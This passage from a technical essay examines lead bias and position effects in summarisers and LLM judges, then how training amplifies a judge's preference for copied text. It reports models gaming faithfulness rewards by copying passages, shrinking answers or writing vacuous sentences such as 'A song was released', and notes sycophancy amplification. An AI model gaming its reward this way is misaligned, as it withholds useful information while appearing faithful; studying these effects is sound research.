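One result counts against pure string matching. Themis rated summaries with a swapped name or a reversed meaning 2, but those with a wrong tense 4. All of these errors change the wording, so the ratings evidently depend on the kind of change. An accurate synonym would be a better test, because it changes the wording and keeps the meaning, but Vasava and Jiang planted only errors.

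## The order of information in a document

The opening of a news story often makes a good summary, because journalists put the main facts there. A judge that favours extracts from the opening may therefore assess news summaries well but misjudge summaries of court rulings or novels. Strong evidence shows that trained summarisers came to rely on a sentence's position in the document. The evidence on judges mostly concerns other effects of order, which are easy to confuse with a preference for openings.

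### The inverted pyramid

A story in the *inverted pyramid* form presents facts in descending order of importance. Its first sentence, the *lead*, usually covers who did what, where and when. Readers can stop at any point and still know the main news, and editors can shorten the story by cutting from the bottom. The historian Mitchell Stephens wrote that the form organises stories "not around ideas or chronologies but around facts" (quoted by the journalism institute Poynter, 2007).

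Earlier reporters usually told a story from its beginning. In 1854 the British correspondent William Howard Russell opened his account of the Charge of the Light Brigade with reflections on valour. He reported only at the end that a cavalry brigade of 650 had charged enemy guns by mistake and lost more than 100 men, so a lead-3 summary of his dispatch would contain no news.

Historians disagree about what changed. Chip Scanlan, in an essay for Poynter (2003), puts more weight on the cost of telegraphing, since one early rate was a penny a character, than on the popular account that American Civil War reporters sent the key facts first in case someone cut the wire, which he calls a myth. He is also persuaded by the historian David Mindich, who traces the form to the coverage of Lincoln's assassination in April 1865. Many newspapers printed a telegram from Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War,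 that opened with the shooting at Ford's Theatre but didn't say the wound was mortal until the fourth sentence.

Errico, April and colleagues (2017) tested the Civil War theory in *The Evolution of the Summary News Lead* by checking 46,841 stories from American newspapers published between 1860 and 1910 for first sentences that gave the core facts. They found none among 2,002 stories from 1865. The share was still only 0.7% in 1890, then rose to 4.2% in 1900 and 11.0% in 1910. They attribute the rise to the spread of science and higher education, but much else changed in those decades, so the count is better evidence against the Civil War theory than for their explanation. It also leaves out very short items, including many wire reports that gave all their facts in a sentence or two.

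Birkner and Keute (2026), in *Is Digitization Turning the Inverted Pyramid Upside Down?*, analysed German news articles from 1924 to 2024 and found that the inverted pyramid was stable throughout the twentieth century but is under pressure online. The openings of recent web articles may therefore be less reliable summaries than those of the older news articles in most research collections.

### How well the opening works as a summary

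Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to pick out the most important sentences in 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. A summary drawn only from the first third would therefore miss about 40% of what readers chose.

People also disagreed about what was important. In a separate exercise, five people summarised each article and highlighted the sentences they had used. Each article had an average of 5.4 sentences that at least one person highlighted, but only 0.6 that three or more people did. When the summary had to answer three set questions, the average number highlighted by three or more people rose to 1.4. A judge asked only which summary is "better" faces the same uncertainty about what the summary should contain.

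Researchers usually measured progress with ROUGE, which compares a summary with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence. The usual score balances how much of the summary appears in the reference against how much of the reference appears in the summary. For ROUGE-1 it is

2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

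Suppose the accurate paraphrase of the bridge story is the ROUGE reference. The extract shares only "Mill Lane bridge" with it and scores 2 × 3/(14 + 19), or 18 out of 100. The inaccurate paraphrase, which blames the buses for the cracks, shares 18 of its 19 words with the reference and scores 95. ROUGE measures resemblance to a reference, not whether a summary is faithful.

On CNN/Daily Mail, lead-3 came close to the best systems of the time:

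| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 40.24 | 17.53 | 36.49 |
| System with the highest ROUGE-1 | 41.59 | 19.00 | 38.08 |

Five of the 13 systems that Kryściński and colleagues examined scored lower than lead-3 on ROUGE-1. The systems' summaries also resembled lead-3 much more than they resembled the human-written references, with ROUGE-1 scores of 52 to 79 against lead-3 and 40 to 42 against the references.

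A small advantage in ROUGE is weak evidence of better quality. When people rated the 13 systems' summaries for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, their ratings had correlations of 0.03 to 0.08 with ROUGE. Lead-3's scores do show, however, that a system could compete on this benchmark using only a document's first three sentences.

### Summarisers that learned position

Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, tested whether neural summarisers were doing something similar. Their models extracted sentences without explicit information about each sentence's position. The researchers trained one version on normal documents and another on documents with shuffled sentences, then tested both on normal documents. The scores below are ROUGE-2 recall, the percentage of the reference's word pairs that the summary contains.

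| Documents | Trained on normal order | Trained on shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| DUC (news) | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Medical articles | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit stories | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Workplace meetings | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Shuffling hurt the models on news and medical articles, which follow conventional layouts. It made no significant difference on Reddit stories and slightly helped on meetings, although those test sets had only 48 and 20 documents.

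The models also made little use of content. Deleting every noun from the CNN/Daily Mail articles lowered the score only from 25.4 to 25.3, though the same deletion lowered the score on meetings from 5.5 to 3.8. On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences the models selected were in the opening, even though 28% of the sentences in the ideal training extracts came from the second half of the article.

Shuffling an article's sentences removes the information carried by their position and also separates sentences that depend on one another. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) separated these two effects in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* by testing articles with their sentences in reverse order as well as shuffled. They used BanditSum, a summariser trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. The table gives the average of BanditSum's three ROUGE scores.

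| Training articles | Tested on normal articles | Tested on shuffled articles | Tested on reversed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| Shuffled | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Reversed | 21.4 | 26.3 | 33.6 |
| None (lead-3) | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 |

The model trained and tested on reversed articles scored almost as well as the one trained and tested on normal articles, even though a reversed news story is hard to follow. It had learned to rely on the end of the article, where the important sentences now were. Moving those sentences therefore caused most of the drop in scores in the mismatched tests, and making the text incoherent caused relatively little.

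The model trained on shuffled articles performed almost equally well on every version, but it scored three points lower than the ordinary model on normal articles. A summariser that ignores position loses useful evidence in news.

### Attempts to reduce lead bias, and one to exploit it

Grenander and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training on shuffled articles before normal ones, had mixed results. For the second, they scored each sentence by its ROUGE similarity to the reference, scaled the scores to add up to 1, and added a penalty to the training objective when the model's own distribution of scores differed from this one.

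The penalty reduced the share of selected sentences that were among an article's first three from 69.9% to 65.1% and raised the average ROUGE score by 0.15. On the 100 articles whose important sentences came latest, the score rose only from 21.6 to 22.0, while the best possible extract scored 42.2.

Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove position from the model's internal representation of each sentence. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict which tenth of the article a sentence came from. They then froze the adversary and trained the summariser to select good sentences while pushing the adversary's predictions towards equal odds for all ten. They repeated the process with new adversaries because, with only one, the summariser still encoded position in a different form.

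The method raised the average ROUGE score on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with less lead bias, from 10.3 to 10.6, and barely changed the score on CNN/Daily Mail. Giving the model no information about position led to a higher score on XSum, 11.4, but lowered the score on CNN/Daily Mail by three points.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that received sentence positions but no words. It scored 31.3 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 31.5 for lead-3 and 32.3 for the full model, so access to the words added only one point.

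Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, used the bias to get free training data. They removed the first three sentences from each of 21.4 million news articles and trained models to write those sentences from the rest. They discarded about 95% of the articles they had collected, including any that repeated one of the opening sentences word for word later on, because the model could have copied the answer. They also required at least 65% of the opening's significant words to appear in the rest of the article.

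This extra training raised ROUGE-1 for the language model BART by 13.7% on one news collection and 6.9% on XSum, without any training on human-written summaries. The resulting models had learned to write the kind of text that opens a news story, rather than simply copy the opening sentences. A general language model is also trained on a great deal of news, so it could learn to associate openings with summaries without anyone intending it. An LLM judge could acquire a lead bias this way, but these experiments trained summarisers and did not examine judges.

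### What language models take from long inputs

Language models favour the start of a document less strongly than those earlier systems. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the average similarity of summaries to the source was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Similarity was at least 5% higher for the beginning than for the middle in only 4% to 8% of cases.

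A summary of several documents may use some more than others, and may also describe some more accurately than others. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tried to isolate accuracy. They used MiniCheck to compare each summary sentence with each document separately, then assigned the sentence to the document that best supported it. A summary with one accurate sentence from each of five documents therefore counts as fully faithful, even though each document supports only a fifth of it.

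On four of six collections, most models showed a U-shaped pattern, with higher faithfulness for the first and last documents than for those in the middle. However, Mixtral favoured the beginning more strongly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on middle documents in a collection with 100 documents per summary. Faithfulness was also scored by an automatic checker, which could produce the same pattern if it penalised paraphrase and models copied more from the first and last documents while rewording the middle ones.

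The researchers then rearranged the documents to put the most relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end, and had GPT-4o summarise them again. They report that GPT-4o was generally most faithful with the original order or with the relevant documents first. Their figures give little support for the second part, because putting the relevant documents first was never the best of the three arrangements. On the 100-document collection, faithfulness was 62.7 with the relevant documents first and 84.6 with them last.

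*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) describes a more tightly controlled experiment. It used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, and each set had one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders, so every article appeared equally often in every position.

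The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which measures similarity using a language model's representations of words. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in those scores. It had no significant effect on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, or on SummaC, which checks consistency. The first article therefore had slightly more influence on the content, but there was no clear sign that the model copied more of its wording or represented it more faithfully. These results come from one model writing about one topic, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and topics.

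### When the source documents move

A judge also reads the source, so the position of information could affect its verdicts. Wan and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4o to decide whether summaries were faithful and comparing its verdicts with human labels. They ranked each summary's source documents by similarity to the summary, then placed the most similar ones at the beginning, middle or end. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

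| Collection | Summaries | Original order | Relevant first | Relevant in middle | Relevant last | Largest change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 90 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 7.8 |
| ChemSumm (chemistry) | 90 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 6.0 |
| PubMed (medicine) | 40 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 |
| ArXiv (science) | 146 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 2.5 |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 377 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 2.4 |

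Reordering shifted accuracy by 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points. In the scientific papers, rearranging sections also breaks up the argument, which might affect a careful human reader too. That explanation does not apply to MultiNews and DiverseSumm, whose documents were already in random order.

The judge's average accuracy was 63.3% with the relevant documents first, 61.7% with them in the middle and 63.1% with them last. The middle may be a slight disadvantage, but the beginning and end are practically equal. Wan and colleagues suggest a lead bias because accuracy changed less on average when the relevant documents came first than when they were in the middle. The results do not establish one, since accuracy changed least when those documents came last, and the measure of change counts improvements as well as losses. Some collections are also so small that a few changed verdicts could move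 the accuracy by several points.

The researchers recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the documents doesn't matter. With GPT-4o, this lowered average accuracy across eight collections only slightly, from 64.1% to 63.3%. But like splitting a source into chunks, it disadvantages sentences that combine facts from several places.

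### When the candidate summaries move

Candidate-order bias depends on where a summary appears in the prompt, not on where its content appears in the source document. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using 200 recent Guardian science articles. Four open models summarised each article, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs.

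The researchers had to deal with length first. On the initial drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge chose the same summary in both orders. Asking for a particular length was not enough, because the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for one model to 7% for another. The researchers had a program count the words in each draft and send it back to the model with the size of the error until the draft met the target. Only four of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. The average difference in length between winner and loser then fell from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

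With length controlled, each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. If a judge picked the same slot both times, its verdict had flipped from one summary to the other. Verdicts flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

| Judge | Article before summaries: first slot twice | Article before summaries: second slot twice | Article after summaries: first slot twice | Article after summaries: second slot twice |
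|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

A judge that chose at random each time would pick the first slot twice on 25% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 25%. DeepSeek's split of 52% to 1% is therefore a strong preference for one slot, while GPT-OSS's near-even split when the article came last could be mostly inconsistency.

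In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. This does not show that judges favour a summary for being near the article's opening, because the adjacent slot is beside the opening only when the article comes last. When the article comes first, that slot is beside its end.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. If so, pairs of similar summaries should flip more often, but the pairs that flipped were barely more alike than those that didn't. Almost all the pairs were close paraphrases, though, so a difference would have been hard to see. The effect did appear in the wider range of summaries that Fang and colleagues used.

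Larger models and reasoning may reduce position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these effects are generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that performance is nearly uniform across positions when models reason at length before answering. Size alone may not be enough, since DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, flipped on more than half the pairs in one layout. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasoned at medium effort, flipped on about a quarter.

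### Allowing the judge to call a tie

Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges answer "Equal", an obvious remedy, often made them less consistent. They counted a judge as inconsistent if it picked the same slot twice or called a tie in only one of the two orders. When judges compared overall quality, adding the Equal option increased inconsistency in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, DeepSeek's inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% even though it used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, so adding the option changed its other choices.

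A longer procedure worked better. Each judge considered consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries for each criterion, and then chose a winner or "Equal". Inconsistency fell by 44% to 65%, to between 11% and 36% of pairs, compared with judging the same four criteria without the analysis or the Equal option.

Most of that consistency came from ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs and chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A developer who collected preference data this way would get no preference for most pairs. That may be the right result for nearly equivalent summaries, but the study had no human labels to confirm that they were equivalent, so it measured the judges' consistency and not their accuracy.

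The judges' inconsistency also varied by criterion. With the full procedure, the median was 43% when they judged informativeness, or which facts belonged in the summary, and 15% when they judged whether the facts were consistent with the article.

Candidate-order bias does not favour copying on its own. Suppose a judge's verdict flips on a share F of pairs, and on the rest it chooses the copied summary with probability q. Averaged over both orders, the copied summary wins with probability

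(1 − F) × q + F/2

If q is 70% and F is 40%, the copied summary wins 62% of the time. The flips add noise, which makes the preference for copying look weaker than it is. They could create a false preference only if copied summaries appeared in the favoured slot more often, for example because a developer always listed the copied summary first and never reversed the order.

### Do claims from the opening score higher?

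If a judge reads openings more carefully than the rest of a document, it should find support for claims drawn from the opening more easily. Suppose it recognises a supported claim 95% of the time when the evidence is in the opening and 85% of the time when it is elsewhere. A fully accurate summary drawn entirely from the opening would score 95% on average, while an equally accurate one that took a third of its claims from the opening would score 88%. Training a policy on those scores would reward it for drawing its claims from the opening.

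A judge that reads the opening more carefully should also catch more false claims about it, so accurate statements from the opening would have the advantage. Sentences copied from the opening would gain the most, because they rarely contain errors.

This step appears to be untested. Wan and colleagues moved whole documents and reported accuracy for supported and unsupported summaries combined. Lower accuracy could mean that the judge rejected more supported summaries or that it accepted more unsupported ones, and only the first error would penalise summaries that draw on the middle of a source. Zarei and colleagues moved the candidates and the whole article but did not change the order of information within the article.

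High scores for lead-3, like those from OpenAI's labellers in 2019, do not show that position itself raises the score either, because an unbiased judge should also rate the opening of a news story highly. Showing this would require moving the same evidence to another part of the source while leaving the summary unchanged.

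## How a preference for copying changes the trained model

A checker or judge may score copied text higher because the text contains fewer errors, because the scorer penalises rewording, or both. Training uses only the score, so a policy can learn to copy in either case. When researchers have used checker scores as the reward, some models have copied heavily and others hardly at all. There is less evidence on preferences from LLM judges. Lee and colleagues trained a summariser on such preferences but did not measure copying.

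### What one more copied sentence earns

The baseline reward that Pham and colleagues use is the fraction of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. Suppose a fraction ρ of the sentences are copied. The checker supports a fraction s_c of the copied sentences and a fraction s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed, R rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, with a slope of s_c − s_a. In an answer of n sentences, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one raises R by (s_c − s_a)/n on average.

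The human labels in RAGTruth give s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981. At those rates, an answer with 30% copied sentences gets a reward of 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103 = 0.909, and one with 90% copied sentences gets 0.971, even though its authored sentences are no more reliable. Copying more is a much easier way for a model to reach 0.971 than making its authored sentences more reliable. If it kept copying at 30%, it would have to raise s_a to 0.966, which means eliminating almost three-quarters of its unsupported authored sentences.

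These support rates come from human annotators, so even a perfect checker would create this incentive. A paraphrase penalty would strengthen it. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of supported authored sentences and no copied ones, s_a would fall to 0.834 and the slope would rise from 0.103 to 0.147.

The slope also depends on the questions. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B (one of the four models in the study) had a slope of 0.025 on ClapNQ, where its own sentences were nearly always supported, and 0.209 on ELI5, where the passages often don't answer the question. A model can therefore gain the most from copying on questions where copying is least likely to produce a useful answer.

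The formula matters because a model copies more in some answers than in others. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and found that answers with more copying tended to earn more reward, for every model and question set. Keeping only the highest-scoring of the eight raised the copy share in every case, before any training.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Preference labels can create the same incentive through a reward model. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, one copied and one reworded, and prefers the copied answer 60% of the time. To reproduce that preference under the softmax rule described earlier (known as the Bradley–Terry model), the reward model must score copies higher by

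r_c − r_a = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. A small β allows the policy to move far from where it started. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, so the odds of copying become

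new odds = old odds × exp((r_c − r_a)/β) = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of copying by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that copied in 10% of its answers before training (odds of 1 to 9) copies in about 86% afterward (odds of about 6.4 to 1).

The objective rewards high scores, not matching the judge's 60% rate of choosing copies. Copying adds 0.41 to the score, and only the KL penalty discourages the policy from doing it every time. The table shows how often a model that started at 10% would copy after training, for three sizes of preference.

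| Labels that favour the copy | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 14% | 46% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 63% | 16% | 61% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The last row matches Mistral-Small's preference in the small test that compared copied and reworded versions of the same content. At the lower values of β, preferences of 55% and 63% both lead to frequent copying, so the difference between them matters less than it might seem.

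A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a copy, and copies always score even slightly higher than other answers, the best of eight will be a copy whenever at least one of the eight is, which happens 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of the time.

### When the enlargement happens

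Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general version of this result. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but their formula applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that copy. Let m_c and m_a be the averages of exp(r/β) over copied and authored answers, and Z the average over all answers. The copying rate then changes by

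p(1 − p)(m_c − m_a)/Z

In the example above, if authored answers get a reward of zero, the increase is 0.1 × 0.9 × (57.7 − 1)/6.67 = 0.765, so copying again rises from 10% to about 86%.

The factor p(1 − p) means that the effect depends on how often the starting model copies. If it never copies, the reward cannot increase copying. Averages of exponentials give great weight to the highest scores. With a small β, a few copied answers with exceptional scores can increase copying even if the typical copied answer scores below the typical authored one. With a large β, only the average scores matter.

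A judge can also prefer copies in most comparisons without causing any increase. Suppose it prefers the copy 60 to 40 on nine pairs out of ten. On the tenth, the copied answer misses the point, and the judge prefers the authored answer 99 to 1. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training pressure is weak and the reward model can represent the judge's preferences exactly, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds over such pairs. Here that is

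0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) − 0.1 × ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ −0.09

Training would therefore reduce copying slightly. This is one reason test results on pairs of equal quality, such as Mistral-Small's, can't predict the effect of training on a judge's labels for ordinary answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested the basic prediction on sycophancy. For each prompt containing a false belief, they produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled responses from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more samples, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as expected from the average scores. However, this experiment only selected responses and did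 not train a model on them.

One suggestion is that AI feedback or explicit rules could avoid the biases of human annotators. This would help with copying only if the AI judge does not itself prefer copies, and judges differ. Gemma showed no clear preference in the test where Mistral-Small favoured copies.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The 86% figure is a result for an ideal case. It assumes that the reward model has learned the judge's preference exactly, that copied and authored answers are equally good, and that training reaches the best possible policy. None of these holds in practice:

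- **Reward models are imperfect.** The one that Lee and colleagues trained on AI labels agreed with human preferences on only 74.2% of held-out pairs of summaries. A reward model can miss a preference for copying, or exaggerate it.
- **Copied and authored answers differ in quality.** If copies are less complete, a judge of overall quality may give them lower scores that cancel the preference for their wording.
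- **Training stops early.** Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data and then chose among saved versions of the model, partly by inspecting their output.
- **The scale of the reward varies.** Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.05. In the formula, this would raise 1.5 to the power of 19, not 10. GRPO changes the scale again by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so two answers that score 0.98 and 0.99 receive practically the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1.

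The example is therefore more useful for explaining how a mild preference could become a strong habit than for predicting how often a particular model will copy.

### Correct labels can also teach copying

The 60/40 judge in the example preferred the copied wording itself. But at the error rates in RAGTruth, even a judge that had no such preference and accurately assessed whether the source supported each sentence would choose the copied one about 55% of the time.

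The effect on the trained model depends on what the reward model can detect. A reward model that detected support perfectly would give equal scores to a copy and an accurate paraphrase. One that could detect only copying would learn to score copies higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which corresponds to a copying rate of 45% at β = 0.1 in the table above. Real reward models fall between these two, and they are likely to rely more on copying the easier it is to detect.

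Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. They describe two ways in which a policy can come to rely on a feature that does not itself make answers better:

- **Mean spurious bias:** the feature is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
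- **Leakage:** the feature is correlated with another that does make answers better, and receives some of the credit.

Training could teach a model to copy, since copying is more common among supported answers. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) explains that the problem remains even with correct preference labels and unlimited data, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not solve it.

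The theory covers a simplified class of policies and has so far been applied to features other than copying. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of cues that reward models exploit. Whether copying belongs on that list depends on how much of it training produces.

### A model that stopped writing its own sentences

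The clearest case comes from Pham and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B using GRPO with no KL penalty. The reward was the fraction of an answer's sentences that were supported. The training set contained 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The model saw each question once and wrote eight answers to it, which GRPO compared with one another.

The prompt told the model to write a complete answer "in your own words". Nothing in the reward checked whether it did so.

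The table shows the results on ASQA. Its last two rows are for models trained with DPO, a method discussed below in "Learning from ranked pairs". Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Answers with no authored sentence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 15.4% | 45.5% |
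| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 81.0% | 27.6% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 37.2% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 24.7% | 43.8% |

GRPO nearly doubled the copy share and cut answers to about a fifth of their original length. Answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point. By the end, four in five answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself.

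A second checker, which was not used in training, judged 96.1% of the few remaining authored sentences to be supported, up from 82.5% before training. This increase does not by itself show that the model learned to write more faithfully, because a model can also raise the figure by writing only the sentences it finds easiest, and this one had almost stopped writing sentences of its own.

Copying explains only part of the gain in reward. Before training, the reward's checker marked 95.8% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B copied on ASQA as supported, so answers made entirely of such sentences would score about 95.8. The trained model scored 98.9, so it must also have become more selective about which claims it made. Short answers made that easier. The reward is the percentage of an answer's sentences that are supported, so an answer with one supported sentence scores the same as an answer with ten,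 and deleting the only unsupported sentence from a three-sentence answer raises the reward from 67 to 100.

The drop in exact match shows that readers lost information. A 14-word answer has little room for several facts, even if every word is accurate.

### The same reward without copying

Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way, learned a different shortcut. Its answers averaged under eight words and contained almost no information, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8, while its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% and its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

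If a question is about a song, a checker would be right to accept the sentence "A song was released", since the passages usually support it. Pham and colleagues call such sentences vacuous because the question alone supports them.

This result suggests that a faithfulness reward does not always lead to copying. Under R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a), copying raises the reward only while authored sentences are supported less often than copied ones. If a model's own sentences say very little, s_a can rise almost to 1, and copying then adds little or nothing. The reward encourages whatever the checker accepts most reliably, and which shortcut a model finds probably depends on what it already tended to write.

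Pham and colleagues ran plain GRPO once on each of these two models, so another run could end differently. They also left out the KL penalty, which made the test unusually harsh. With the penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share on ASQA hardly changed, though its answers still became shorter and it declined more questions.

### Learning from ranked pairs

The two DPO models learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of writing new ones during training. Pham and colleagues paired answers the base model had written to the same question and marked the one with the larger share of supported sentences as preferred. DPO then raised the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, compared with the starting model. Every preference came from the checker's scores, so the results are still evidence about checkers, even though the models were trained on preference data.

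Under DPO, copy share rose from 38.8% to 53.4%, a smaller change than under GRPO, and the model kept most of its exact-match score. DPO never scores the new answers a model writes during training, which may have limited how much the model learned to copy.

Pham and colleagues tested whether the model learned to copy only because the preferred answers contained more copied text. They built a second set of pairs in which the two answers' copy shares differed by at most two percentage points and their lengths by at most one sentence. After training on these pairs, the model's copy share still rose, to 44.9%. They conclude that a preference for better-supported answers is enough to make a model copy more from the passages.

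In Moya and colleagues' terms, matching the pairs removes nearly all of the mean bias, so any remaining effect could be leakage. But an authored sentence that closely follows a passage without repeating five words in a row does not count as copied, and checkers accept such sentences more often. The preferred answers may therefore have stayed closer to the source in a way the matching did not control.

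It is also unclear how much matching the pairs helped. Copy share rose by 14.6 points with ordinary pairs and 6.1 points with matched ones, but reward also rose less with matched pairs, by 3.3 points instead of 7.5. In both runs, copy share rose by just under two points for every point of reward. Matching may have weakened the training overall more than it steered the model away from copying, but one run of each kind isn't enough to tell.

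### Credit for the whole answer

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, which makes it hard for the policy to learn which sentences earned the reward. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and scores 1. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are 1 and −1. GRPO makes the copied sentence in the first answer more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely.

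They then counted how often this happens, using answers from all four base models to questions from four collections. The table sorts about 150,000 sentences by type. A *grounded* sentence is one that the model wrote itself, is supported by the passages, and is not vacuous. A sentence is pushed up if its answer scored above the group's average, pushed down if it scored below, and left alone if it scored exactly the average. The last row combines the three types of authored sentence.

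| Type of sentence | Pushed up | Pushed down | Left alone | Pushed up, of those moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored, unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |
| All authored | 43.5% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 61% |

Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changes, it raises the probability of copied and grounded ones at nearly the same rate. Pham and colleagues conclude that assigning credit to whole answers can't steer a policy away from copying.

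The last row of the table suggests why copying increases even though grounded sentences do slightly better than copied ones. The checker may reject a sentence the model writes itself, and on average GRPO pushes up 61% of the authored sentences it moves, compared with 72% of the copied ones. Copying is therefore safer for a model that often fails to write grounded sentences, though writing would be the better strategy for a model that could do so reliably.

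### Training summarisers to be entailed

Google researchers had used a similar reward three years earlier and found much less copying. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum. They first trained it on the dataset's own summaries, then rewarded it with the logarithm of an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article supports the summary. The model received this reward only at the end of each summary, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model.

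They anticipated that such a reward might lead to copied or uninformative summaries, so they reported coverage, density and length. They also asked three people to rate each of 100 summaries from every model. The table shows two versions, one with a strong KL penalty and one with a weak one, that also used different sampling temperatures.

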